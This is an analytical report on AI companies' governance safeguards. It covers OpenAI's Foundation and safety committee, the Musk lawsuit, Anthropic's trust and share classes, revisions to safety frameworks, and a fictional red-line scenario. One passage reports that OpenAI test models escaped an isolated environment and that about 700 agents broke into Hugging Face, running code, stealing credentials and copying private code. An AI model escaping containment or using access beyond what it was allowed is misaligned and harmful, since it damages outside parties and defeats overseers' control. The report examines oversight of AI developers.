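| Directors consider only the mission in safety and security matters | The company's charter | The Foundation's written approval |
| The safety committee must approve company actions on safety and security | A contract between the Foundation and the company | Agreement between the two; California must promptly receive material amendments |
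| The safety committee can halt a release | The Foundation's own rules and the memorandum | Advance notice to California; removing the power would also breach the memorandum |
| The promises to California, including the notice periods | The memorandum | Written consent from both OpenAI and the attorney general |

The charter provisions would also need the usual vote of the company's board and shareholders. Delaware obtained very similar commitments, including advance notice of significant governance changes.

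The rule on safety decisions is stricter than a PBC's ordinary balancing duty. If a new model would bring in $5 billion but might help criminals attack hospitals' computer systems, directors of an ordinary PBC could weigh the money against the danger. OpenAI's directors may not consider the money. The rule still leaves them to decide what the mission requires, so they may consider the model's benefits to the public and could argue that a delay would let a less careful rival take the lead.

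It also matters who decides what counts as a safety question. Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule for not explicitly covering other areas where profit and the mission can conflict, such as lobbying. The public cannot easily check what the rule covers, because OpenAI has not published the contract with the safety committee or the 2024 board resolution that sets out the committee's authority.

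The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation. It can halt a model's release even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board but may attend its meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

The 21 days' notice gives California's attorney general time to hire experts at the Foundation's expense and, if necessary, go to court, but it does not give the state a veto. Both attorneys general reserved the right to go to court, according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*. Unlike Hershey's trustees under Pennsylvania's 2002 law, OpenAI did not accept the burden of proof, so an official trying to stop a change would have to persuade a court under general charity law.

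### The same people on both boards

The memorandum does not forbid the Foundation's board from giving up its Class N shares, though doing so would presumably count as a change of control and require notice to California. As with the Scott Trust in 2008, much depends on the stewards in office at the time.

By September 2026, all of the OpenAI Foundation's ten directors except Kolter also sat on the board of the company they were supposed to control. When the company needs the Foundation's approval, those nine directors have a duty to the company as well as to the Foundation. The contract that gives the safety committee its approval right is also between these two organisations, whose boards are nearly identical.

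OpenAI says that it shares directors to avoid "fragmented governance" and to advance its mission and commercial success together. A single group of directors can act faster and with fuller information, but separate boards are useful when the two aims conflict. The memorandum's remedies are modest: annual training on the directors' two sets of duties, and a second Foundation-only director within a year.

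Not For Private Gain (2026) reported in early September, less than two months before the deadline, that OpenAI had not designated that second director. OpenAI had added two directors in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, but each joined both boards. Vélez runs Nubank and Vince runs BNY, and both banks are OpenAI customers.

According to Not For Private Gain's reading of the charter, shareholders can also remove the company's directors by a two-thirds vote, but shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If the Foundation voted a 26% stake against a removal, about 90% of the other shares would have to support it. The Foundation would then choose the replacement. This makes a shareholder takeover of the board unlikely, but large investors could still pressure individual directors who seem too willing to sacrifice profit.

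### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, argued in court that OpenAI had already broken its original mission lock. He accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves. He wanted the court to remove both men, dismantle the for-profit company and make OpenAI and Microsoft pay the nonprofit up to $150 billion, according to WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

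Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, compared the restructuring to a museum gift shop that takes over the museum and sells the Picassos, the Daily Journal reported. OpenAI's lawyers answered that Musk had attached no conditions to his donations, and that the company had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind. Musk was also competing with OpenAI through xAI.

The jury rejected Musk's claims on 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and about two hours of deliberation. The nine jurors found that he had missed a three-year deadline for suing (Fortune, 2026). Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the claims. The verdict form shows that the jurors did not decide whether anyone had breached a trust (The Decoder, 2026). Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California.

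The verdict did not settle whether OpenAI's changes were lawful, but it shows a difficulty for any donor who wants to enforce a mission. Because OpenAI's structure changed over many years, a donor who sued as soon as the subsidiary appeared would have had little harm to point to, while waiting to see how the subsidiary behaved risked missing the deadline. The attorneys general were not parties to the case, so the verdict did not decide what they could do.

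### The safety committee at work

The trial also produced the best public evidence that the safety committee uses its power. Kolter testified that it had twice formally requested delays to models, and that its questions before final reviews had delayed others. He said the committee had met no pushback. OpenAI has not disclosed which models these were or why the committee wanted more time, so outsiders cannot tell how much OpenAI lost by waiting.

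A more serious test came on 21 July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from an isolated computing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. About 700 AI agents, or copies of models working on their own, took part. They ran code on Hugging Face's servers, stole internal credentials and copied private code. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". After some of the agents crashed an internal server, OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests on 7 July.

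The power to halt a release could not have prevented this, because the harm occurred during testing. The committee's authority also covers how OpenAI develops models, so it could have asked for tighter controls on the tests if it had known about the warning signs. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee. OpenAI says it will oversee the investigation.

Part-time directors would struggle to follow the work of thousands of employees even if they received every relevant report. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The Foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026 and still had no chief executive by September. The memorandum entitles it to reasonable help from the company's staff, free of charge, and lets the Foundation's board settle disagreements about how much help it needs, so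 a shortage of oversight staff would be partly the board's own choice.

### Who can rewrite the safety framework

OpenAI writes and revises its main safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company decides whether a model is safe to release. The memorandum does not require shareholders, the Foundation's full board or either attorney general to approve revisions. The safety committee's contract covers company actions relating to safety and security, so the committee might have to approve revisions, but confirming this would require seeing the contract.

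As of early September 2026, OpenAI had last revised the framework in April 2025, before the restructuring, so it did not mention that the safety committee now belonged to a separate Foundation. OpenAI says in the framework that it will review the document at least once a year. It also expects to update it again before any model reaches a "critical" level of capability, because the framework does not yet specify safeguards for that level.

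In August 2026 OpenAI determined that Astra, then an unreleased model, might have critical capabilities for cyberattacks. It paused some of Astra's training and testing until it could meet a stricter security standard, and announced on 18 August that it would update the framework. On 28 August it restarted its largest training run. The pause suggests that the framework still affects expensive decisions. But OpenAI was choosing its safeguards when it already had the model and was under pressure to resume work, which the promised update should have avoided.

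OpenAI had also published the Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to comply with Californian and European rules. Not For Private Gain calls it a "watered-down version" of the Preparedness Framework. The Preparedness Framework says that OpenAI will stop developing a model that reaches certain critical capabilities, and it applies to models that only OpenAI's staff use. The Frontier Governance Framework leaves out the promise to stop development and mostly concerns models released to outsiders. On outside testing, it says only that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input".

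California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of the framework it publishes under state law. OpenAI risks a fine if it breaks this narrower document, while its stronger promises remain company policy. The law may encourage this split, because a developer that adds a demanding promise to the legally binding text can be fined for breaking it.

The safety committee can halt a release regardless of OpenAI's thresholds, so it would keep that power under a weaker framework. But with weaker published rules, outsiders would have less to check OpenAI's conduct against, since the committee's judgement is largely private.

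OpenAI made another specific promise in the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles rather than a legal charter. If a safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping it. The attorneys general made the company adopt these principles. However, Not For Private Gain points out that the promise is not in the company's certificate of incorporation, where it would have to be to bind the company legally.

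### More money and narrower control

OpenAI argues that the new structure serves the mission better because the Foundation now has far more money and the company can raise what it needs. News reports in 2023 put the nonprofit's stake at about 2%, although it was also entitled to all profits above the caps. In March 2026 the company raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. If all that money bought new shares, the Foundation's stake fell to about 22% but was worth roughly $190 billion.

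Whether the Foundation gained from the exchange depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. OpenAI has not disclosed the full details of the caps, but suppose they would have limited everyone's returns to a combined $1 trillion, with the Foundation receiving 2% of that and everything above it. If the company paid out $800 billion, the Foundation would have received $16 billion under the old terms and would receive $208 billion with a 26% stake. If it paid out $10 trillion, the Foundation would have received just over $9 trillion under the old terms and would receive $2.6 trillion with the new stake. On these invented figures, the old terms become better for the Foundation once payouts pass about $1.3 trillion.

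The Foundation also has a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. That would make up part of the difference if OpenAI became extremely valuable. But Not For Private Gain warns that it also gives the Foundation a reason to prefer speed when caution might be better for the public.

So far the Foundation has spent little of this wealth. It has committed $25 billion to health and to protecting society from AI's risks, and in March 2026 it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the next year. That $1 billion is about half a percent of its stake, whereas a private foundation would have to distribute 5% a year. Most of the stake is shares in a private company, which are hard to sell quickly. But Altman has said he expects OpenAI to have AGI by the end of 2026, and if he is right, money spent ten years from now may come too late to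 help society prepare.

Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. That goes too far, since the board tried and failed to impose its judgement in 2023, and Kolter has since testified to two formal requests for delay. Not For Private Gain is more measured, describing the outcome as a substantial improvement on the 2024 plan but a significant downgrade from the nonprofit's previous control.

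The critics are right that the mission, which used to come first in every decision, now has priority only in some. OpenAI has a stronger argument about enforcement, because the attorneys general, who could always have intervened, now have specific written promises to enforce and regular meetings with OpenAI's leaders. *Not For Private Gain* accepts that this could produce more oversight in practice.

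Eldar and Ørberg suggest that the restructuring moves OpenAI from a company that should carry out a social mission towards one that earns money for charity. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, supported that reading at the Musk trial when he called the nonprofit "a grantmaking organization" and said that the company "ensures safety". OpenAI's funding argument is strongest if grantmaking is the Foundation's main job. But the charitable purpose concerns AGI itself, so grants for medical research would not make up for failing to stop the company from releasing a dangerous system.

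### What a stock market listing would change

In August 2026 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told employees that the company would go public in 2027 or sooner. A listing would not by itself end the Foundation's power to appoint directors, because that power comes with the Class N shares and does not depend on the size of the Foundation's stake. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that this power and the safety committee's contract will survive. If the listing requires new shares that vote on directors, the Foundation must normally approve them in writing, so its board could set conditions.

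Selling new shares would also dilute the Foundation's stake. With 26%, the Foundation could block a director's removal only if about a tenth of the other shares did not support the removal. If its stake fell to 20%, that share would rise to at least a sixth.

Lawsuits over the balancing duty would also become easier to bring. At OpenAI's March valuation, the stake plaintiffs need would fall from about $17 billion to $2 million. A charity or a group of concerned investors could afford that, but so could a fund that thinks the directors are giving up too much profit.

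A stock market listing would probably make OpenAI easier to monitor, because American securities law requires public companies to disclose their main risks and many of their important contracts. If OpenAI had to disclose the safety committee's contract, outsiders could see which decisions need the committee's approval. But the share price would reflect the cost of every delay the committee ordered, and many of the employees whose support the board lost in 2023 own shares.

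## Anthropic: a trust that elects directors and a founders' voting share

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 each on 18 November 2026, and trading began the next day (Anthropic, 2026). Its rival OpenAI is still preparing to list. Buyers of Anthropic's shares received a claim on the company's profits but almost no say in its decisions. A trust holds one special share that elects most of the board. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds another, which carries just over half the votes on nearly everything else.

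Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) is a purpose trust like Patagonia's. Its main power is to choose directors, whereas Patagonia's trust holds every vote in the company.

### The 2023 design

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC) and has reworded its stated public benefit once. Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, quotes a 2021 document that commits the company to developing AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". In every later document he examined, up to 2024, the aim is "the long term benefit of humanity". Both versions are very broad, but the newer one gives a cautious director a slightly better argument for holding back a product that people would find useful now, because it refers to long-term benefit.

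The trust is meant to correct the main weakness of a PBC, whose directors may weigh the mission but owe their seats to shareholders. Anthropic writes in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it wanted directors with the right incentives at "key junctures", when its decisions could affect people far beyond the company. It gave five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic the power to choose a growing part of the board. The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors.

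The trust's power comes from a special class of stock, Class T. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that the trust would at first elect one of five directors, then two, and finally three. Each increase depended on how much time had passed or how much money the company had raised. Founders and investors could therefore see how the trustees behaved before the trust could elect a majority of the board, but the trust had little power in the company's early years.

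Trustees also receive advance notice of certain important actions. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post by loops (2026) on the discussion forum LessWrong, gives as examples the transfer of a sufficiently capable AI model and the transfer of a majority of the shares. The notice gives trustees time to object or to act through their directors, but it doesn't let them veto the action.

The board later grew to seven seats, and the trust was responsible for filling four of them. The trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug maker Novartis, in April 2026. A month later another of its directors, Jay Kreps, resigned, and loops found his seat still empty on 7 October. His resignation left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, so the trust's directors had outnumbered the others for less than two months. Under the charter at the time, the chief executive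 could normally break a tie.

### A way round the trustees

The 2023 design allowed a large enough supermajority of stockholders to change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. There is a reasonable case for such an override, since Anthropic has described the trust as an experiment, and a body that chooses its own members could become incompetent or pursue its own mission. Denmark deals with this danger through a state agency that can remove a foundation's directors, but no agency supervises the LTBT.

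The override also lets investors remove a check on their own influence. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objects that stockholders could apparently "overrule, modify, or abrogate" the trust under unpublished terms. It argues that Anthropic had not shown the trust could do anything its stockholders disliked.

Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a reference entry with automated fact-checking, puts the threshold for changing the trust's powers at 75% of the voting power until November 2025, excluding nonvoting preferred stock and the trust's own shares. The only other route depended on majorities of the founders' stock and the preferred stock. Investors in private companies usually hold preferred stock, so the founders and a group of investors may have been able to change the trust's powers without reaching 75%.

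By October 2026, according to loops, the charter had no provision letting stockholders override the trust. Converting the trust's share into an ordinary one required the trust's consent and supermajorities of several other classes of stock. loops presumes that any remaining override is in the trust agreement, the private document that governs the trustees.

That would make legal sense. Delaware law gives a class of stock its own vote on a charter amendment that harms its special rights, so the trust could normally block an amendment removing its power over the board. But a trust agreement could require the trustees to consent whenever enough stockholders demanded it. The charter also refers to a voting agreement that seems to include the trust, and that document could limit how the trustees use their share.

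Neither agreement was public on 7 October. loops called on Anthropic to publish both and thought it might do so as part of the listing. The charter describes the trust's powers over the board, but outsiders need these agreements to know what other people can do to the trust.

### Five classes of shares

Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration statement for its listing, lists five classes of stock. The table also draws on *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

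| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders | One per share, but at most 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| T | The LTBT, with one share | Elects a majority of directors | No |
| F | The founders' company, with one share | 50.1% of the general vote, including elections for the other directors | No |
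| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

The Class F share's votes rise in proportion to the Class A votes. If Class A holders have 1,000 votes, the Class F share has about 1,004, and if Anthropic doubles the number of Class A shares, the Class F share has about 2,008. Unlike the Novo Nordisk Foundation, the founders therefore cannot lose their majority through new share issues while the Class F share exists.

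Each of the seven founders also owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth almost $20 billion at the listing price. Together these shares make up roughly a tenth of the company. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of this stake, which would leave the seven with about 2% of the company and 50.1% of the general vote. Each would still have about $4 billion in stock and therefore, unlike the trustees, a large financial interest in the company's success.

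Investors bought 1.127 billion shares in the offering, including those the underwriters had an option to buy, according to Anthropic (2026). Nearly all were newly issued, so the company raised about $92 billion before fees. It sold around 6% of its equity and gave up no control. Someone who bought every Class A share on the market would still lose to the founders in a general vote.

The listing made it easier to sue over the balancing duty. At the company's May valuation of $965 billion, plaintiffs needed a stake of over $19 billion; they now need $2 million, or about 24,000 shares. But the directors still have the strong legal protections that defeated the plaintiffs in the MPower case.

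Anthropic separates votes from profits but has no asset lock. Its investors' profits are uncapped, whereas a charity owns 94% of Bosch's capital. The nearest equivalent at Anthropic is its Public Benefit Fund, which received 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of the company, worth about $70 billion at the listing price. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the fund will donate to charitable organisations and may help people directly, such as workers who lose their jobs to AI. The fund has no general votes, so it cannot defend the mission inside the company.

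Putting so much power into two shares limits investors' control, but it may also make it easier for a government to take over the company. Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, suggests that the American government could seize only the Class T and Class F shares. The Constitution requires fair compensation for private property, but neither share has any claim to profits, so a court might set a price far below the value of the whole company. Porcaro thinks this is unlikely soon, because shareholders would sue and engineers might leave.

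### The seventh director

Anthropic writes on the cover of its registration statement that the trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove" a majority of the directors. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) counts four of the seven seats as the trust's. But "generally" allows for exceptions, and the Associated Press article *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) describes an important one.

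According to Ortutay, the trust alone elects three directors. Stockholders elect another three, and the founders have 50.1% of the votes in those elections. The trust nominates the seventh director but needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove that person. Ortutay reports that the founders are likely to control this committee.

This account is compatible with the wording on the cover and with a sentence Porcaro quotes from the amended filing, that the trust and the founders' company can "collectively" elect the whole board. The trust can therefore count on three directors rather than four.

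The exception matters more because of who sits on the nominating committee. Stock exchange rules normally require independent directors to choose a listed company's board candidates. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, explains that Anthropic is exempt because the trust's power over the board makes it a "controlled company". Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, a co-founder and its president, on the committee. The trust's control over the board therefore allows a founder to sit on the committee that can limit that control.

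Suppose the board votes on releasing a powerful model that might help criminals attack hospitals. The three directors elected solely by the trust want to wait, and the three elected by stockholders want to release it, so the seventh director decides. If that person favours release, the trust cannot bring in someone more cautious unless the committee agrees.

If the trust and the committee cannot agree on a candidate, the seat may stay empty. The vote would then be three to three, and under the October charter the chief executive, Dario Amodei, would normally break the tie. If that rule still applied after the listing, the founders would lose little by rejecting the trust's candidates.

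A serious argument for requiring agreement on the seventh director is that someone both the trustees and the founders accept might have more authority with employees in a crisis. OpenAI's board could not make its dismissal of Sam Altman last because it had not won over the people who kept the company running. The founders also can't appoint an ally to the seat on their own, because the trust has to nominate the candidate.

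But the arrangement makes the trust weakest when its trustees disagree with the founders, which is when their independence would matter most. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay that trustees who disagreed with their directors would have to remove them, and "may not be able to remove a majority".

### Can founders and employees overrule the trust?

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing to mean that the founders will largely run Anthropic for as long as they hold the Class F share, and that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

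Employees would have a say through their Class E shares. The cover of the registration statement limits the votes of these shares to "certain limited matters", which it does not list. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), a newsletter's guide to the filing, says the shares carry votes on "specified protections". In September, *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (Business Standard, 2026) had relayed a report that employees would cast tie-breaking votes on some issues.

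These descriptions are consistent with Mowshowitz's reading but do not prove it, because none of them specifies whether the trust's powers are among the protected matters. If they are, an employee vote could either protect the trust or be used to defeat it. Founders who needed the employees' approval to weaken the trust would have less freedom than founders who could do it alone, but they would still have a way to weaken it that does not depend on the trustees.

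Employees might guard the mission well, because they know more about the company's models than any outside investor and many may have joined because of its stated purpose. But they work for the founders, and many own stock whose price could fall if the trustees delayed a product. They would be most likely to side with the chief executive, as OpenAI's employees did in 2023, if the trustees had just done something expensive and unpopular.

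Under Delaware's ordinary rules, a change to Anthropic's stated purpose would need a proposal from the board and then a majority of shareholder votes. The founders have that majority, so public investors could neither force nor prevent the change. The trust's three directors could stop the proposal before it reached shareholders if the seventh director joined them. Stokel-Walker describes changes to the governance structure as very difficult because several parties have to agree. This arrangement gives much stronger protection than a PBC has by default, but it depends heavily on the trustees and founders not losing interest in the purpose at the same time.

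### When the founders disagree or leave

The founders must vote the Class F share as a group. If most of them cannot agree on how to vote, the share's votes are generally split in the same proportions as the Class A vote. Public investors could therefore gain real influence over general votes if the founders fell out, though the founders would still vote their own Class A shares.

The Class F share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders still at the company. Class A holders would then have all the general votes and could elect the directors the trust doesn't choose. By that point, the founders may have given away most of their shares, so control of those votes could pass to large investment funds or to a single buyer.

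Anthropic has prepared for this. KSL reports that the board would then become staggered, with three-year terms, which would slow a buyer trying to replace the directors whom stockholders elect. The trust would also keep its own directors, because the Class T share has no expiry date. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left.

While the founders are in charge, the trust is an additional check on people who chose the mission themselves, but after they leave, it would be the main obstacle to investors who might not share that mission. The nominating committee would also become more important, since a committee influenced by investors could use any remaining right to reject the trust's seventh candidate.

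Anthropic has also considered what would happen if someone with no commitment to the mission came to hold the Class T share. The company's directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions, but these would give limited protection because the new holder could choose directors who gave the mission very little weight.

### Who the trustees are

In 2023 Anthropic named five trustees:

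- Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative;
- Jason Matheny, who ran the research organisation RAND;
- Kanika Bahl, who led the development charity Evidence Action;
- Zachary Robinson, who led an organisation in the effective altruism movement;
- Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

Only Shah remains, and he now chairs the trust. The other trustees in November 2026 were Richard Fontaine, who runs the think tank Center for a New American Security; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist who joined in October. The fifth seat was vacant.

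Anthropic describes the trustees as people with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The current four cover the last three areas well, but none has made a career in AI safety research. Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body.

A defender of the current trustees could point out that their job is to choose directors, not to test models, and that people who have led a central bank or a large health charity have long experience of judging executives. Stubbs has led large scientific projects and belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the American government. Daniela Amodei praised his record of following evidence "even when it went against the prevailing wisdom of the field".

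This defence would be more convincing if the trustees had chosen a director with a background in AI safety. The trust's three directors in October were Narasimhan, the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee. Narasimhan's experience in the drug industry is useful, because drug companies also have to decide when a product is safe enough to release. But if Anthropic's own researchers concluded that a dangerous model was safe, neither the trustees nor the directors they chose would be well placed to find the mistake without outside advice.

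In September 2026, the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, appointed Christiano, one of the LTBT's first trustees, to its board. Stokel-Walker reports that he also attends the commercial company's board meetings as a nonvoting observer.

Other critics are more concerned about whose interests the trustees represent. *Anthropic Is Already Part of the Security Establishment* (2026), published in the socialist magazine Jacobin, argues that Anthropic's choice of trustees reveals what the company thinks humanity's interests are. The article focuses on Fontaine, whose think tank it describes as close to the American security establishment. It also criticizes Bernanke's role in rescuing banks after the 2008 financial crisis.

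A trust that oversees technology with military uses has good reason to include someone who understands national security, and Fontaine has only one vote. But three of the four trustees have worked in or advised the American government, while the trust's purpose concerns all of humanity. People outside the United States have no part in choosing the trustees.

The trustees are also less independent of the company than their lack of shares might suggest. In January 2026 the trust appointed Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, as a trustee (Anthropic, 2026). In August he left to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. Nothing suggests that the prospect of a job affected his decisions as a trustee, but a trustee who hopes to work for the company has a reason to avoid conflict with its leaders. The trust could reduce this risk by barring trustees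 from working for Anthropic for several years after they leave.

The founders helped to select the first trustees, who then appointed their successors. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the structure is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The Scott Trust is a similar gamble, but its directors have a newspaper's long record to guide them, while Anthropic's trustees have to apply a one-sentence purpose to a technology that changes every few months.

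### Revising the Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic can revise its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, without a stockholder vote. Before the 2026 revision, the chief executive and a designated officer proposed changes, and the board approved them in consultation with the trust. Trustees could argue against a revision but could not block it, so they had to rely on the directors they had chosen.

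In February 2026 this procedure allowed Anthropic to drop its pledge to pause the training of potentially dangerous models. The pledge was valuable because it applied regardless of what competitors did. Suppose tests showed that a half-trained model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, and Anthropic had no reliable way to prevent this. The pledge would have required Anthropic to stop training even if a rival was about to release a similar model. Anthropic could now treat the rival's progress as a reason to continue.

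The company's reasons included unclear test results, slow governments, and safeguards that no single developer could build. These are arguments for rewriting the pledge, and perhaps for making it more precise. But the argument about competition would apply to almost any safety promise that costs money. Anthropic already had competitors when it made the pledge in 2023. If their progress is reason enough to abandon it, the pledge offered protection mainly when keeping it cost little. Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell University, raised the same concern about AI companies' current restrictions. She asked Ortutay whether the companies will "start to rethink some of those guardrails" as competition grows.

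Anthropic's best reply is that a pause by a careful developer could leave the lead to a reckless one. Whether a pause would make the world safer depends on how quickly the rival would catch up, how much worse its safeguards would be, and whether the pause might persuade others to slow down too. A company that wants to keep going has an interest in pessimistic answers to all three, so it would help to have someone without a financial stake answer them. The trust could do this well, but under the policy's old rules the trustees could only offer their opinion.

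At the time of the February revision, Narasimhan had not yet joined the board, so directors chosen by the trust held at most three of the seven seats. When the July version came into force, Kreps had left and they again held three. Neither revision therefore shows how a board with a majority of trust-appointed directors would vote on a weaker safety policy.

The listing documents suggest Anthropic still prefers collective restraint. According to Mowshowitz, the company will let outside evaluators work on the inside, but will take other steps to slow development of the most advanced AI only if the whole industry does. Mowshowitz also reads the filing as saying that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to speed up its own AI research, and accuses the company of playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

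Those costs could be very large, because Anthropic will need revenue to pay for its commitments to buy computing power, which Mowshowitz puts at roughly $800 billion. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. Google's Class N shares carry no votes on safety policy, but a long delay that reduced revenue could put some of that money at risk. Neither the trust nor the founders' share protects Anthropic from this financial pressure.

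By 30 November, eleven days after trading began, Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models. This is good evidence that the founders' control can protect an expensive safety decision from public investors, who had no way to stop it. Dario Amodei, a founder, announced the pause himself, so it isn't evidence of the trust's power.

The trust would face a harder test if the founders wanted to release a model and the trustees wanted to wait. Popular AI notes that the registration statement denies the trustees any authority over strategy or daily management. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had also not seen an explicit rule leaving such decisions to the board. The trustees could advise against the release and replace the three directors they control, but by then the model might already be in use. At OpenAI, the nonprofit's safety committee can directly order the company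 to halt a release.

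## What the cases share, and how each would hold an AI safety rule

These mission locks differ in more than the power to halt a release. The table compares all the cases on the five questions about any lock and shows how each mission failed or came under strain.

| Case | What it locks | Who can amend it | Who chooses the stewards | Who can enforce it | Who pays | Loss or strain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
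| Delaware PBC | A public benefit and a duty to weigh it | The board and a majority of votes | Shareholders | Shareholders with 2%, or $2 million if listed | Shareholders | Allbirds sold its business and deleted its purpose |
| Bosch | The split between votes and capital | Mostly the voting partnership | The partners | The charity and the family, on narrow grounds | The charity and the staff | Job cuts |
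| Novo Nordisk | The foundation's purposes and its control | The foundation's board, with state consent | The foundation's directors; staff elect three | A state agency | Outside investors and the foundation | Commercial decline and a new company board |
| Patagonia | A purpose, and votes the trust cannot sell | The trust, on unpublished terms | The founder's family | A private protector | Environmental nonprofits | No test yet without the founder |
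| The Guardian | The paper's independence and an asset lock | Perhaps all five shareholders together | Sitting directors | No outside body | The endowment | Sale of the Observer |
| Hershey | Income for a school; since 2002, limits on selling control | A court must allow a sale the attorney general opposes | Sitting trustees | The attorney general | The school and other shareholders | Attempted sale |
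| Ben & Jerry's | A board's authority over the social mission | The parent and long-serving directors | Independent directors nominate, the parent elects | The company, by suing its parent | The parent | Disputes with the parent, then the loss of most directors |
| OpenAI | The Foundation's power over directors; priority for the mission in safety decisions | The Foundation, with the company's board and shareholders | The Foundation's board | Two attorneys general | Investors, staff and the Foundation | Staff revolt and the need for capital |
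| Anthropic | A public benefit and the trust's right to elect directors | The board and founders for the benefit; the trust must agree to convert its share | Sitting trustees | The company and some large stockholders | Investors, founders and staff | A safety pledge outside the charter |

Most of these arrangements determine who controls a company and let those in control decide how it behaves. Bosch's structure keeps buyers out but doesn't limit job cuts. Patagonia's promise to give away 1% of sales comes closest to a fixed rule on conduct, and anyone with the sales figures can check it. None of these companies has locked in a ban on releasing a dangerous product, so the cases don't directly test whether such a ban would hold.

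Formal repeal of a mission was also uncommon. xAI and Allbirds dropped their public benefit commitments, but in other cases the founding text stayed the same while trustees sold a newspaper, a parent company pushed out independent directors, or employees threatened to leave. Anthropic gave up its training pledge without changing its charter. A higher voting threshold for charter amendments would have prevented almost none of these events.

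Public officials changed the outcome at Hershey and OpenAI. But both disputes are famous, and people notice cases less when an official could have acted but didn't.

The people who pay for a mission often have little say in it. According to *AI Governance*, an essay by the investment firm Variant, the Novo Nordisk Foundation holds about 28% of the company's equity and 77% of its votes. If the foundation made the company give up $100 million of profit to sell insulin more cheaply, it would bear about $28 million of the loss and other shareholders about $72 million. Those shareholders could do little except sell. Investors in an AI developer have more influence because the company repeatedly needs new money from them.

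### One red line in five places

Suppose Calder Labs, a fictional AI developer, adopts a safety rule. If a model completes more than 40 of 100 test tasks drawn from making a biological weapon, the company will not release it until an outside tester confirms in writing that the model's safeguards work.

Calder then trains a model that completes 55 tasks. The tester needs another four months, a rival is about to release a similar model, and Calder expects to lose $200 million in sales for each month it waits. Whether Calder waits may depend on where it wrote the rule.

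| Where the rule is | Who must agree to drop it | Who could sue or intervene if Calder ignored it |
|---|---|---|
| Company policy | Calder's board or executives | Probably nobody, unless the policy is also a framework that state law requires |
| PBC charter | The board and a majority of the outstanding votes | Shareholders, and possibly Delaware's attorney general |
| Charter of a controlling foundation | The foundation's board and, in Denmark, at least one state agency | The state agency, or an attorney general for an American charity |
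| Terms of a purpose trust | Whoever the trust document names, possibly nobody | The protector or another named enforcer |
| Veto list of a golden share | The golden share's holder, the board and the voting shareholders | The golden share's holder |

As a company policy, the rule would last only as long as Calder's leaders wanted it. They might not even need to repeal it, because they could give the model to 500 corporate customers as a "research preview" and argue that only general availability counts as a release. A tighter definition would rule this out, but the same leaders could revise it.

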